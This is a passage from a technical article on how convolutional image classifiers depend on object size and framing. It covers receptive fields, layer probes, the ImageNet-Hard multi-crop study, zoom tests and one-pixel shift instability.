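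They also trained a separate probe on each position of VGG16's feature maps. In early layers, the central positions gave the best accuracy and the corners the worst, possibly because receptive fields near the edge take in more of the padding around the image. At Conv8, the four inner positions alone matched the whole network's accuracy. By the last layer, every position did about as well as the average over all positions. The layers after the border apparently spread an existing answer across the map, which would also explain their low saturation.

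The border is less sharp in a ResNet. Its residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so features computed with a small receptive field can skip some layers and reach later ones. On 32-pixel images, ResNet-18 kept improving well past the border. Removing the residual connections made it behave like a VGG network and lowered its accuracy from 84.6% to 79.1%.

Accuracy was also higher with a smaller receptive field. The standard ResNet-18, whose receptive field is 435 pixels by the formula above (413 in the preprint), reached 84.6%, while a variant designed for CIFAR-10, with a field of 109 pixels, reached 92.0%. But the variant shrinks the image less in its early layers, so its last feature map for a 32-pixel image has 4 × 4 positions instead of one. This finer map may account for part of the gain.

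Later work supports using the receptive field to guide network design, within limits. *Should You Go Deeper?* (2021) uses it to adapt networks to the input resolution before training. *Receptive Field Refinement for Convolutional Neural Networks Reliably Improves Predictive Performance* (Richter and Pal, 2022) reports gains from small changes of this kind in twenty well-known architectures. However, *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) found that neither the theoretical receptive field nor the region with a noticeable influence correlated with accuracy across ResNets and their variants. These findings are compatible because fitting the receptive field to the objects can improve a given design without determining which of several designs is best.

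In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) give reason to doubt that the receptive field is the whole explanation. They trained a 17-layer VGG-style network on 100 ImageNet classes at 32 and at 224 pixels, then trained probes on each layer, both for these classes and for other datasets. For the other datasets, probe accuracy began to fall at layer 9 in the 32-pixel network and at layer 13 in the 224-pixel one, so more layers were useful at the higher resolution. If the network follows the layout of VGG19, as its description suggests, its border layer for 32-pixel images is layer 8, close to where the decline began. For the original classes, however, the 32-pixel network reached 95% of its final probe accuracy only at layer 14, so layers beyond the border evidently still helped with this harder task. Harun and colleagues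 averaged each feature map to a single vector before probing it, which may have made the earlier layers look less informative than they were. The 224-pixel images also contained more detail, so comparing the two networks does not isolate the effect of object size.

### Neurons that detect one pattern at several sizes

Probes measure whole layers, but some of the division by size is visible in individual neurons (a neuron here means one kernel's output across all positions). In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found families of neurons in GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, that detect transformed versions of the same pattern, such as curves at different angles. Other neurons detect circles of different sizes, with small circles detected in early layers and large ones in later layers.

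The weights between layers show how such a family can arise. Small curve detectors feed into a small circle detector, and a few layers later, large curve detectors feed into a large circle detector through a similar arrangement of weights. Like the plus sign in Altstidl and colleagues' illustration, a circle needs a separate detector for each range of sizes, and training on photographs seems to produce several.

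The evidence is mainly visual. Olah and colleagues chose some of their examples because the weights were unusually tidy, and they warn that members of a family may differ in small ways. To check that curve detectors are rotated copies of each other, researchers rotated an image that activates one detector, and the others responded in turn. The corresponding check for circle detectors would be to resize a circle, but the article describes only the rotation test. A circle is also a much simpler pattern than a dog or a car, so a family of circle detectors doesn't show that networks have detectors for each size of a whole object.

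Object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects they find, are built with a similar division of layers by object size. In the detector studied in *Disentangle Object and Non-object Infrared Features via Language Guidance* (2026), layers P3 and P4 handle small and medium objects, and the deeper P5 handles large ones. An ordinary classifier doesn't assign object sizes to layers, and its answer comes from the last layer alone.

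### Where the network keeps information about size

A layer may also contain information about how large the object is, whatever its class. Graziani, Lompech and colleagues (2021), in *On the Scale Invariance in State of the Art CNNs*, tested for this in InceptionV3 and ResNet-50, both trained on ImageNet. They kept the input at 299 × 299 pixels and relied on the natural variation in object size between photographs of albatrosses, kites (the birds) and racing cars. They approximated the object's share of each photograph by dividing the area of the box around it by the area of the picture. They then averaged each layer's feature map over its positions and fitted a linear regression to predict this ratio from the averages.

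They scored the predictions on held-out photographs with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. In InceptionV3, whose main blocks run from mixed0 to mixed10, R² for the albatrosses was negative up to mixed2. It jumped to 0.59 at mixed3, peaked at 0.84 at mixed8 and fell to 0.54 at mixed10. For the logits, R² was −0.12. R² never exceeded 0.08 in the same network with random weights, so training must have produced the size information. Results for the other two classes and for ResNet-50 were similar.

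Graziani and colleagues attribute the low early values to narrow receptive fields, but part of the jump at mixed3 may come from the regression itself. They fitted it to about 309 albatross photographs, and the outputs up to mixed2 have 256 or 288 values each. When a least-squares fit has nearly as many values as examples, it can match the noise in the examples and predict new ones very badly. This problem often eases when values far outnumber examples, as they do from mixed3 on, where the outputs have at least 768 values. R² in the controls also jumps at mixed3, from −14.4 to −0.47 with random weights and from −20.6 to −1.81 when the regression is fitted to shuffled sizes. The peak at mixed8 is more reliable, because neither control has a similar peak.

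The fall at the end suggests that the final layer discards most of the size information, although the team acknowledges that a linear regression can miss information present in another form. A medical task provides some independent evidence of the loss. The team cut InceptionV3 off after mixed8 and trained a new output to predict the average area of cell nuclei in microscope images. The mean error fell from 81.9 pixels with the full network to 54.9.

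Graziani and colleagues fed the network white noise at various resolutions and could predict the image's width from the deep layers almost perfectly, although the images contained no objects. The prediction failed when they averaged only the positions whose receptive fields lay entirely inside the image. The network's information about image width therefore comes mainly from the padding at the borders and has little to do with how large an object looks.

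### From "separates the classes" to "the network uses it"

A successful probe shows that information is available in a layer, but not that the rest of the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its hidden layer holds the values i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second value and ignores the other two. A probe can recover i + j perfectly from the first value, even though changing that value would never change the output.

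A layer can still contribute to a network's accuracy after probe accuracy has levelled off. *The Tunnel Effect* (2023) called the late layers on this plateau the "tunnel". According to Harun and colleagues, its CIFAR-10 experiments trained a network on two tasks in succession and found that swapping the tunnels from the two stages did not reduce accuracy. Harun and colleagues repeated the swap with a ResNet-18 trained on 50 ImageNet classes and then on 50 others. Replacing the first tunnel with the second cut accuracy on the first task from 64.0% to 37.6% at 32 pixels and from 74.4% to 54.3% at 224 pixels.

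Those late layers clearly mattered to the output, but replacing them does not prove that they recognise anything. For example, a layer might only put its input values in the order that the next layer's weights require. A probe would be no more accurate after this layer than before it, because a probe learns its own weights for any order, but replacing the layer would still ruin the network's output. A probe curve can therefore be flat across a layer that the network needs.

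The choice of probe matters too. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a probe's accuracy reflects its own capacity as well as the contents of the layer, and that researchers disagree about the remedy (citing Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021). A simple probe may miss information, while a powerful one may perform computation that the network never does. Researchers also commonly delete the direction in a layer's output that a probe relies on and check whether the network gets worse. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies sequence models, argues that this is not a test of necessity. Other directions may carry the same information, which is one reason for caution.

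Richter and colleagues changed network architectures and retrained the networks. Their results support a link between object size, receptive field and the layers where classes become separable, but are weaker evidence that a particular layer in a trained network is responsible for recognising small objects. A more direct test would disable one layer at a time in a trained network and compare how much this harms recognition of small and large versions of the same objects.

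### What a saliency map shows about an object

A saliency map colours each part of an image by its estimated influence on the classifier's answer, and people often read it as a record of what the network "looked at". One common type uses the gradient of a class's logit with respect to each pixel to find regions where a very small change would raise or lower the logit. This gradient may not show what happens when an object disappears. For example, a "dog" logit might rise when either a head or a body is visible and then stay level. When both are visible, the gradient is zero for each, although covering both would remove all the evidence for a dog.

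Class activation maps, the grids of local scores described earlier, avoid this problem because the scores average exactly to the logit, apart from a constant. But they divide the logit among positions in the last feature map rather than regions of the image. In ResNet-50, each of those positions has a receptive field wider than a 224-pixel image. In the position-by-position probes on VGG16, every position in the last layer held about as much information about the class as the whole map. A bright patch may therefore lie some way from the pixels that produced it. The maps are also too coarse to clearly outline an object smaller than one 32-pixel step.

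Even so, the localisation results of Zhou and colleagues show that high scores often fall on the object. To check a particular picture, one can use a patch to cover the object and, separately, a background region of the same size, then compare how far the logit drops. A much larger drop for the object is good evidence that the answer depends on it, provided the patch doesn't resemble something the network recognises.

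## Showing a classifier 324 framings of each image

Changing only the framing of a picture can also show how much a classifier's answer depends on an object's size and surroundings. In the 2023 study that introduced the ImageNet-Hard test set, Taesiri and colleagues showed six classifiers 324 framings of every test picture and counted how often at least one framing produced the right label.

The framings come from the resize-and-crop procedure described earlier. The software resizes the picture's shorter side to S pixels, where S takes 36 values from 10 to 1,024. It then divides the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and crops a 224 × 224 square around the centre of each cell. Of the 36 sizes, 26 are above 224 pixels (zooming in), nine are below (zooming out) and one is exactly 224. The software fills any gap at the edge with zeros, which appear black.

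At the largest size, each crop shows about 5% of a square picture. At the smallest, the whole picture is only 10 pixels across on a black canvas. Black margins are also common at intermediate sizes. The centres of the outer cells lie S/6 from the edge and each crop extends 112 pixels in every direction, so the off-centre crops of a square picture include some black whenever S is below 672. Many framings are nearly identical, because eight of the 36 sizes lie between 640 and 720 pixels.

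The framing can change both the label and the confidence. For one ImageNet photograph of a junco, a small bird, ResNet-50 predicts "flagpole" with 30% confidence in the standard framing, "robin" with 43% in another, and "junco" with 95% in a third.

### How often at least one framing works

The table gives the percentage of images that each network labels correctly in the standard framing, in at least one of 36 selected framings, and in at least one of all 324. ViT-B/32 is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. CLIP ViT-L/14 is a transformer that OpenAI trained on captioned images from the web, and it picks the class whose text description best matches the image. The last row shows the expected score from guessing at random without repeating a class.

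| Network | ImageNet, standard | ImageNet, best of 36 | ImageNet, best of 324 | ImageNet-A, standard | ImageNet-A, best of 324 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.16 | 85.19 | 90.03 | 1.75 | 42.23 |
| VGG-16 | 71.37 | 92.30 | 95.30 | 2.69 | 58.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.75 | 94.46 | 96.78 | 0.21 | 66.68 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.75 | 95.05 | 97.19 | 9.64 | 78.03 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.03 | 94.19 | 96.78 | 71.28 | 98.45 |
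| Blind guesser | 0.1 | 3.6 | 32.4 | 0.5 | 100 |

ViT-B/32 reached 98.91% when Taesiri and colleagues also accepted labels from ReaL, a later relabelling of ImageNet. Only 0.39% of the images were misclassified by every ImageNet-trained network in every framing. Some of these were too dark or blurred to make out. Others showed an object in a rare form, a misleading shadow, or several objects that the accepted labels did not all cover.

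AlexNet, from 2012, gets 90% of ImageNet right when given the best framing of each image, about as much as the best ConvNeXts of 2022 get right with a single framing (87.8%). Taesiri and colleagues therefore suggest that much of the progress between the two may have come from networks getting better at finding the informative region of a picture and ignoring the rest, rather than at describing what is there. They call this the zooming hypothesis.

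### Testing the zooming hypothesis

These scores are upper bounds, because an image counts as correctly classified if any of its 324 framings produces the right label. Only someone who already knows the label can pick a framing that works.

Random guessing cannot explain most of the gain on ImageNet. Taesiri and colleagues selected the 36 framings by taking the one with which the most images were correctly classified, then the one that added the most of those remaining, and so on. With 36 distinct random guesses among 1,000 classes, one would be right for 3.6% of images, whereas AlexNet reaches 85.19%. But a classifier's guesses aren't random, and if it rates five similar breeds of dog almost equally, small changes in framing may lead it to name each in turn until one matches the label. Its measured accuracy then rises even if no framing shows the dog any better.

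The chance baseline for 324 framings is too high because it assumes that a random guesser never repeats an answer, whereas ResNet-50 constantly repeats its predictions. On ImageNet-A, 324 guesses without repeats would cover all 200 classes, which makes ResNet-50's 66.68% look worse than chance. If the guesser could repeat answers at random, its score would fall to 1 − (199/200)^324, or about 80%. ResNet-50 must repeat itself far more than that, because many of the framings are almost the same picture. A fair baseline would allow only as many different guesses per picture as ResNet-50 makes. If ResNet-50 typically predicted 20 classes per picture (an invented figure), the fair baseline would be 10%. The 32.4% baseline for ImageNet is too high for the same reason.

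About half of ResNet-50's gain on ImageNet requires no enlargement. The nine framings with S fixed at 224 differ only in which part of the picture is visible and where it sits in the square. Objects in them are slightly smaller than in the standard framing, which uses an S of 256. ResNet-50 labels 86.39% of the pictures correctly in at least one of these nine framings, 10.6 points more than in the standard framing. With all 324 framings, the gain is 21.0 points. The 10.6-point gain may come from hiding distracting surroundings, which would fit the zooming hypothesis, or simply from having more attempts.

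Taesiri and colleagues also ran the search on pictures with the main objects masked. ResNet-50 labelled 6.18% of these correctly in the standard framing and 30.30% with the best framing. Backgrounds contain real clues, such as water around a boat, but the search finds many "correct" answers without the object. Blind guessing would get about 23% right, since this version of the search used at most 234 framings.

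Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, repeated the 324-framing search and compared the results with ReImageNet, a new human relabelling of ImageNet. Among the pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong in the standard framing, at least one other framing produced the listed label for 90.0% of those with a correct label and 78.3% of those with a wrong one. Wrong labels may be produced this often because a crop sometimes isolates a similar-looking object. Since 28% of ResNet-50's errors were on mislabelled pictures, roughly a quarter of the errors for which the search found the listed label involve a wrong label. The exact share is uncertain because ReImageNet and ReaL disagree for 14% of pictures on whether the label is right.

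Guo also found that the search rescued 87% of the correctly labelled pictures in which the object covered less than a tenth of the frame, about the same as the 90% rescued overall. This suggests that enlarging small objects was not the main benefit, because the search would then have rescued a larger share of these pictures than of the rest.

The comparison between AlexNet and newer networks also doesn't support a strong version of the hypothesis. AlexNet needs 324 attempts to reach 90%, while ConvNeXt reaches 87.8% with one. When ConvNeXt-Base also gets 324 attempts, it reaches 97.16% on ImageNet and 87.16% on ImageNet-A, where AlexNet reaches only 42.23%. On ImageNet, choosing the best framing narrows the gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50 from 20 points to 7, partly because both scores approach 100%. AlexNet fails on 1.8 times as many images as ResNet-50 with the standard framing and 3.1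 times as many with the best framing. If the two networks represented objects equally well and differed only in which part of the image they used, the best framing should bring this ratio closer to 1.

Results on drawings are similar. On ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches, accuracy with the best of 324 framings is 29.53% for AlexNet, 47.64% for ResNet-50 and 89.00% for CLIP. Taesiri and colleagues accept that such unusual pictures require better features as well as better framing. Poor framing causes many errors, but the newer networks also recognise more when the framing is good.

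### Datasets with the object in the middle

To find the useful regions, Taesiri and colleagues counted the images that ResNet-50 could classify correctly from each of the nine positions with at least one size. On ImageNet with the ReaL labels, position made little difference. ResNet-50 could classify 96.77% of images from the central position and between 94.53% and 95.92% from each of the others. On ImageNet-A, it could classify 46.49% from the central position but only 21.17% to 27.61% from each of the others.

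ObjectNet has a similar bias, but it is mainly vertical. The classifier solved 69.30% of images from the centre position, about 62% from the positions to its left and right, and 47% to 50% from those in the top and bottom rows. The team attributes this to the tall, narrow format of the smartphone photographs, which puts the upper and lower positions further from the middle than those at the sides.

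Because of this bias, enlarging every ImageNet-A picture and cropping it to the centre raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. (The starting figure differs slightly between experiments, partly because of software versions.) Some improvement was almost inevitable, because ImageNet-A's builders chose pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong. However, the other ImageNet-trained networks also improved steadily as the enlargement increased, so selection does not fully explain the gain.

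Guo's results suggest why enlargement helps on ImageNet-A. He applied a selection rule similar to ImageNet-A's to ImageNet validation pictures, with a ResNet-50 limited to ImageNet-A's 200 classes. In the correctly labelled pictures that the network got wrong, the object covered a median of 21% of the frame, compared with 44% for all pictures of those classes. Selecting pictures that ResNet-50 gets wrong apparently favours small objects, which zooming in makes larger. ImageNet-A pictures also tend to contain more objects than ImageNet pictures, so a tighter crop may also remove distractions.

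A new classifier could therefore improve on ImageNet-A by giving more weight to the centre of the picture, without getting better at recognising unusual-looking objects. Zooming in is also an easy way to raise the score. ViT-B/32 scores 24.69% when its most confident prediction across many zoomed-in framings is used, slightly more than a vision transformer that other researchers had trained specifically for robustness (24.1%).

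### When a wider view helps

Zooming out rarely helps on photographs. With ResNet-50, 7.59% of ImageNet pictures can be classified correctly only by zooming in, and 0.40% only by zooming out. This count favors zooming in because the search includes almost three times as many enlarged sizes as reduced ones. On ImageNet-Sketch, 2.23% of images can be classified correctly only by zooming out. A sketch often has little texture, so the network depends more on the outline, and the standard crop may cut off part of that outline. In one example, the animal's whole body fits into the frame only after zooming out.

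Taesiri and colleagues cropped the centres of ImageNet-A and ObjectNet pictures at 11 sizes from 128 to 448 pixels. The ImageNet-trained networks became more accurate with more zoom, but CLIP was most accurate at the standard size of 256 pixels and got worse at smaller and larger sizes.

The team offers two explanations for why a fixed central crop did not help CLIP. The model may already ignore irrelevant surroundings, so removing them has no benefit, or it may need some background to recognise an object, which would fit earlier findings that it performs poorly on tightly cropped objects. The second explanation fits the results better, because CLIP's accuracy fell, whereas removing something it ignores should make little difference. But a central crop can also cut into the object, so the experiment does not establish which explanation is correct.

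Tighter framing can help or harm CLIP, depending on the dataset. Taking its most confident answer from many zoomed-in framings at different positions raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 71.28% to 76.57%, but lowered its accuracy on ObjectNet from 66.32% to 60.20%.

### Letting the network choose the framing

In practice, the right framing isn't known in advance, so Taesiri and colleagues tried two simple ways of combining the classifier's predictions. One averages the probabilities over all zoomed-in framings (136 for ResNet-50), and the other takes the most confident prediction. For ResNet-50, the table compares both with the older ten-crop method, which averages over crops of the four corners, the centre and their mirror images.

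| How ResNet-50 answers | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard framing | 75.75 | 0.21 | 36.18 | 22.91 |
| Average over zoomed-in framings | 77.30 | 6.23 | 34.22 | 17.80 |
| Most confident zoomed-in framing | 73.24 | 16.11 | 34.56 | 16.89 |
| Ten-crop average | 77.43 | 1.00 | 29.86 | 24.74 |
| Best of 324, chosen with the label | 96.78 | 66.68 | 76.83 | 47.64 |

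On ImageNet, averaging over the framings gains 1.6 points of a possible 21.0, slightly less than the ten-crop method, which needs much less computation. AlexNet gains 0.8 of a possible 33.9. Choosing the most confident answer makes ResNet-50 less accurate than it is with the standard framing. The network evidently labels most pictures correctly in at least one framing, but its confidence does not reliably identify which one.

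Taking the most confident answer across framings works best on ImageNet-A, probably because only a few framings show the object well and averaging dilutes their effect. On ordinary photographs, where most framings give the right answer, this method can let one misleading crop override the others.

Taesiri and colleagues then tried a more elaborate approach based on MEMO, a method that Zhang, Levine and Finn proposed in 2021. MEMO adjusts the network's weights separately for each test picture. It makes 16 altered copies of the picture, averages the network's probabilities over them, and calculates the entropy of the average:

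entropy = − sum over classes c of average p(c) · log(average p(c))

The entropy is low when the network confidently gives the same answer for all the copies. MEMO changes the network's weights to lower the entropy, then uses the adjusted network to classify the original picture. The standard version of MEMO makes the copies by chaining distortions such as rotations and colour changes. Taesiri and colleagues instead used the random rectangular crops from standard ImageNet training.

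ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet was 76.13% without MEMO, 77.27% with the original MEMO and 77.50% with the modified method, which uses crops. In the same order, its accuracy was 0.00%, 0.83% and 1.31% on ImageNet-A, and 35.92%, 38.38% and 38.85% on ObjectNet. On sketches, the original did slightly better than the modified method, with 27.63% against 27.53%. Averaged over five datasets and three versions of ResNet-50, accuracy was 36.75% without MEMO, 39.26% with the original and 39.54% with the modified method.

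Most of the benefit therefore comes from MEMO itself. Crops improved accuracy by only 0.28 points more than other distortions, too little to conclude much about zooming, although they made the method about 1.6 times as fast. The adjusted network also classifies the original picture rather than a selected crop, so MEMO trains it to give consistent predictions across framings without choosing one. A few heat maps show the last layer responding more to the object after the adjustment, but they are weak evidence that the network has learned to find the right region.

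Earlier systems that learned where to zoom mostly dealt with fine-grained tasks, such as telling bird species apart. In such tasks, the deciding detail may be as small as a patch of plumage, and the classes are similar enough that zooming in on the wrong region is less likely to suggest an unrelated one.

### The pictures that no framing solves

Taesiri and colleagues built ImageNet-Hard from pictures that CLIP ViT-L/14 got wrong in all 324 framings. They found 13,925 such pictures in ImageNet, five related test sets, and ImageNet pictures to which they had added snow, fog, blur and other damage. They removed 295 that were obviously unusable, then 2,280 whose labels 41 student reviewers found doubtful, and finally 370 from classes that are hard to tell apart, such as "bathtub" and "tub". The remaining 10,980 pictures form the test set.

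In the standard framing, AlexNet classified 7.34% of the images correctly, ResNet-50 14.74% and ViT-B/32 18.52%. CLIP scored only 1.86%, but this figure is of little use for comparing it with the others because the team had selected images that CLIP got wrong. *When Dynamic Data Selection Meets Data Augmentation* (2025) uses ImageNet-Hard to test whether a ResNet-50 trained on a selected part of its data can still classify difficult images, and reports that its accuracy holds up or improves.

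Networks with a higher input resolution did better. EfficientNet-B0 scored 16.57% at 224 pixels, EfficientNet-B7 23.20% at 600, and EfficientNet-L2 39.00% at 800, the best result in the study. These networks also differ greatly in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution. CLIP improved only from 1.86% at 224 pixels to 2.02% at 336, although selecting images that CLIP had misclassified probably lowered both scores.

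Adding artificial detail to the images did not help. The team used GigaGAN, an image generator, to enlarge them to 4K resolution with plausible invented detail, then shrank them to each network's usual input size. ResNet-50 lost 0.81 points and EfficientNet-L2 lost 10.58.

Many of the remaining pictures are hard only because their labels are wrong. The original team estimated that 14.7% had label errors. Guo audited the pictures and estimated about 36%. In the half that comes from ImageNet, 32% of the pictures have no correct label according to ReImageNet. In the other half, one volunteer found wrong labels in 41% of the 143 sampled pictures they could judge, a much less certain figure.

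Selecting the images that a classifier gets wrong in every framing concentrates label errors. Guo ran CLIP's 324-framing test on the whole ImageNet validation set, accepting only the original labels. CLIP never gave the accepted label for 3.3% of the pictures. Of these, 53.6% were mislabelled, compared with 11.1% of the full set. By these figures, about 16% of all mislabelled pictures failed the test, but only 1.7% of correctly labelled ones did. Testing more framings removes correctly labelled pictures from the failures faster than mislabelled ones, so the share of label errors among the remaining pictures rises.

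The best of 103 public classifiers that Guo tested scored 42.2% on ImageNet-Hard with the original labels and 55.5% when Guo also accepted corrected ones. This overstates the improvement, because the classifier still gets credit for matching wrong labels. For the ImageNet half, Guo also tried accepting only classes that ReImageNet's annotators had found in the picture. On pictures with at least one such class, this raised the best model's accuracy from 64.3% to 65.3%.

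Small objects are common among ResNet-50's errors but almost absent from the correctly labelled pictures that CLIP misclassifies in all 324 framings. For nearly all small objects, at least one framing evidently works. The correctly labelled pictures in ImageNet-Hard are therefore probably hard mostly because of unusual forms, poor image quality or several competing objects.

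## Confidence as a picture is gradually enlarged or shrunk

ResNet-50 gave conflicting answers for the junco photograph under very different framings. When researchers change the size in small steps, the network's answers follow a gradual trend with sudden jumps.

### A toy confidence curve

The averaging formula for logits gives a first idea of the trend. Suppose that an object covers n of the 49 positions in the last feature map, that the local score for its class is 30 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and that the other 999 classes score 0 everywhere. (All these scores are invented.) Then

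confidence = exp(30·n/49) / (exp(30·n/49) + 999)

The logit rises linearly with n, but confidence follows an S-shaped curve. Confidence is about 1% when the object covers 4 positions, 20% at 9, 95% at 16 and 99.98% at 25. It passes 50% at about 11 positions, or 23% of the frame, and near that point one more position adds about 15 percentage points.

The label is correct at every size in this example. At 4 positions, the right class has a probability of only 1.1%, but each of the others has 0.1%. The label can be wrong if the background counts as evidence for another class. Suppose every position off the object scores 12 for one wrong class, as open water might for a class of boat.

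| Positions covered | Share of the frame | Right class, neutral background | Right class, misleading background | Wrong class, misleading background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8% | 1.1% | 0.02% | 98.4% |
| 9 | 18% | 19.8% | 1.3% | 93.5% |
| 16 | 33% | 94.7% | 80.9% | 14.6% |
| 25 | 51% | 99.98% | 99.97% | 0.01% |

When the object is small, the network assigns little probability to the correct class on either background. On the neutral background, the top probability is also low, so the user can tell that the answer is unreliable. On the misleading background, the network is 98% confident in a wrong answer. Entropy, the measure of spread that MEMO uses, is 6.89 on the neutral background, close to the maximum of 6.91 for 1,000 classes, and about 0.2 on the misleading one.

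The toy model fixes the local score at 30, but in real pictures that score depends on the object's apparent size. The model also leaves out cropping: close enlargement cuts away context and eventually parts of the object, so real confidence can fall again once the object is too large. The curve applies only when the object's share of the frame changes, not when someone resizes the whole picture.

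### Enlarging pictures in ten steps

In *Impact of Scaled Image on Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Hu and Shi (2022) zoomed in on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each class, in ten steps. At each step they cut 6 more pixels from both the width and the height, up to 60, and enlarged what remained to the original size. They called the resulting 500,000 pictures ImageNet-CS. The table gives the percentage that each network classified correctly.

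| Network | Original | 6 pixels cut | 12 pixels cut | 30 pixels cut | 60 pixels cut | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 85.83 | 84.60 | 83.94 | 81.61 | 74.97 | 10.86 |
| VGG19 | 82.51 | 81.08 | 80.38 | 77.55 | 69.46 | 13.05 |
| DenseNet | 82.14 | 80.91 | 80.53 | 78.54 | 72.31 | 9.83 |
| MobileNet | 80.70 | 79.39 | 78.97 | 76.71 | 69.75 | 10.95 |
| GoogLeNet | 75.87 | 75.04 | 74.69 | 72.69 | 66.33 | 9.54 |
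| AlexNet | 71.59 | 70.51 | 70.06 | 67.09 | 58.62 | 12.97 |

Every network's accuracy fell steadily, by between 9.5 and 13.1 points in all. Deeper networks were more accurate but lost almost as much, with a drop of 11.0 points for the 18-layer ResNet and 9.9 for the 152-layer one. Three newer variants of ResNet-50 were more accurate than the standard network on the enlarged pictures. One of them used AugMix, which trains on mixtures of distorted copies of each picture, but its accuracy still declined.

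These losses are compatible with the FixRes experiments, in which ResNet-50 gained accuracy when the test images grew from 224 to 288 pixels, because the two studies enlarged the images differently. Touvron and colleagues kept the view the same and drew extra detail from the original file, while Hu and Shi discarded the margins and enlarged the rest by interpolation, which adds no detail. Interpolation alone also seems to lower accuracy. For all six networks, removing the first 6 pixels lowered accuracy by more than removing the next 6, although both cuts narrowed the view by the same amount. Resampling blurs the picture slightly even when the enlargement is tiny, and only the first step introduces that blur.

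The percentages are also hard to generalize to other pictures. AlexNet and ResNet-50 usually score about 56% and 76% on ImageNet's validation pictures, so starting scores of 72% and 86% suggest that many of the pictures came from the training set. The enlargement is uncertain too, because it depends on the picture's original size. Cutting 60 pixels from the width enlarges the remainder 1.37 times if the picture was 224 pixels wide, but only 1.14 times if it was 500.

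Hu and Shi recorded accuracy but not confidence, so their curves do not show whether the new wrong answers were given with low or high confidence. Their results do show that predictions for a single picture can change irregularly. As they enlarged a photograph of a snail, ResNet-50's prediction went from right to wrong, back to right, and then to wrong again, with labels such as "isopod" and "leaf beetle". They concluded that the boundaries between classes lie close together. One example cannot establish how common such reversals are, but another team had already measured how often tiny changes alter the label.

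### Jumps after a change of one pixel

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six pretrained CNNs on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In one test, they shrank each picture until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black canvas of the network's usual input size, and then enlarged it to 101 pixels without moving it. The input resolution stayed fixed, while the object's width and height grew by 1% and its share of the frame by 2%.

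Moving or resizing a picture by one pixel changed the more modern networks' top label roughly 30% of the time when the picture was about 100 pixels, and roughly 10% of the time when it was about 220 pixels and nearly filled the canvas. The toy curve cannot produce such jumps, because a 2% larger share of the frame raises its logit by 2%, which adds at most 3 or 4 percentage points to confidence.

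Some label changes are swaps between two classes with nearly equal probabilities, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the original top class changed. For one version of ResNet-50, shifting the small picture by one pixel changed the label in 29% of cases, and the probability changed by an average of 9.3 percentage points over all pictures. Even if all of that change came from the pictures whose label changed, their average would be 32 points. In several of the paper's examples, the probability drops from near certainty to almost nothing, but such large drops cannot be typical.

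Azulay and Weiss trace the jumps partly to subsampling, the step in which a layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second position. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example. Take the row of values

0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1

and keep the larger value of each successive pair. The result is 0, 1, 0, 1, with an average of 0.5. If the row moves by one place, with the value that drops off one end returning at the other, the result is 1, 1, 1, 1, and the average doubles. A network that ends in global average pooling would then pass a quite different value to its final layer.

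By the sampling theorem, if a feature map varies slowly enough, the values at the positions kept by subsampling determine all the values between them, and their sum is the same wherever the pattern falls on the grid. If a detector responds only when a feature is exactly at the centre of its receptive field, the response can fall between the kept positions and be lost.

This argument is exact for shifts but only approximate for changes in size. When a picture grows from 100 to 101 pixels, its parts move by different fractions of a pixel, depending on how far they are from the fixed corner, so each part can land differently on the grid. Enlargement also changes the parts slightly, so a network could respond differently even without subsampling.

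### How far anti-aliasing helps

The standard remedy in signal processing is anti-aliasing, which blurs a signal before subsampling it. Zhang's example takes the larger value of every neighbouring pair, including overlapping ones, then blurs the result and keeps every second value. The two versions of the row now give 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Both average 0.75, so global average pooling would remove the difference.

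Zhang added such filters to several networks and retrained them on ImageNet. With the strongest filter, ResNet-50 gave the same label to two shifted copies of a picture 91.3% of the time, up from 89.2%, and its accuracy rose from 76.2% to 77.0%. He also tested short clips in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. When the picture's size changed, the filter reduced how often the label flipped between consecutive frames by about a sixth, from 11.32% to 9.45%.

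Azulay and Weiss tested networks with Zhang's blur filters on small pictures placed on a black canvas. A one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time, compared with 18% to 20% for ordinary networks from the same software package. One reason is that later steps can undo the effect of the blur. In their example, two shifted copies of a blurred signal become 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0 after subsampling, and both add up to 8. If the next layer passes on only values above 5, the sums become 0 and 6.

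*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes another subsampling method that engineers can combine with blur filters, and tests it with shifts in which pixels leaving one edge return at the other. Azulay and Weiss found that a small network without any subsampling was perfectly stable under shifts, but they considered the computation impractical for large images. Neither approach guarantees stability when an object changes size, because both deal only with shifts.

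The jumps also come from the training pictures. In nearly all ImageNet photographs of Tibetan terriers, for example, the dog's face fills the centre of the frame, so a network can do well in training without learning to recognise a distant terrier. To test this explanation, Azulay and Weiss used ResNet-50's pooled features to measure how closely each test picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the predicted label of the most typical pictures, but it changed that of the least typical ones nearly 30% of the time. All these pictures were framed normally, so the black canvas cannot be the cause. On CIFAR-10, training with shrunken pictures on black backgrounds made a network more stable, but mainly on pictures altered in the same way.

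### Shrinking only the object

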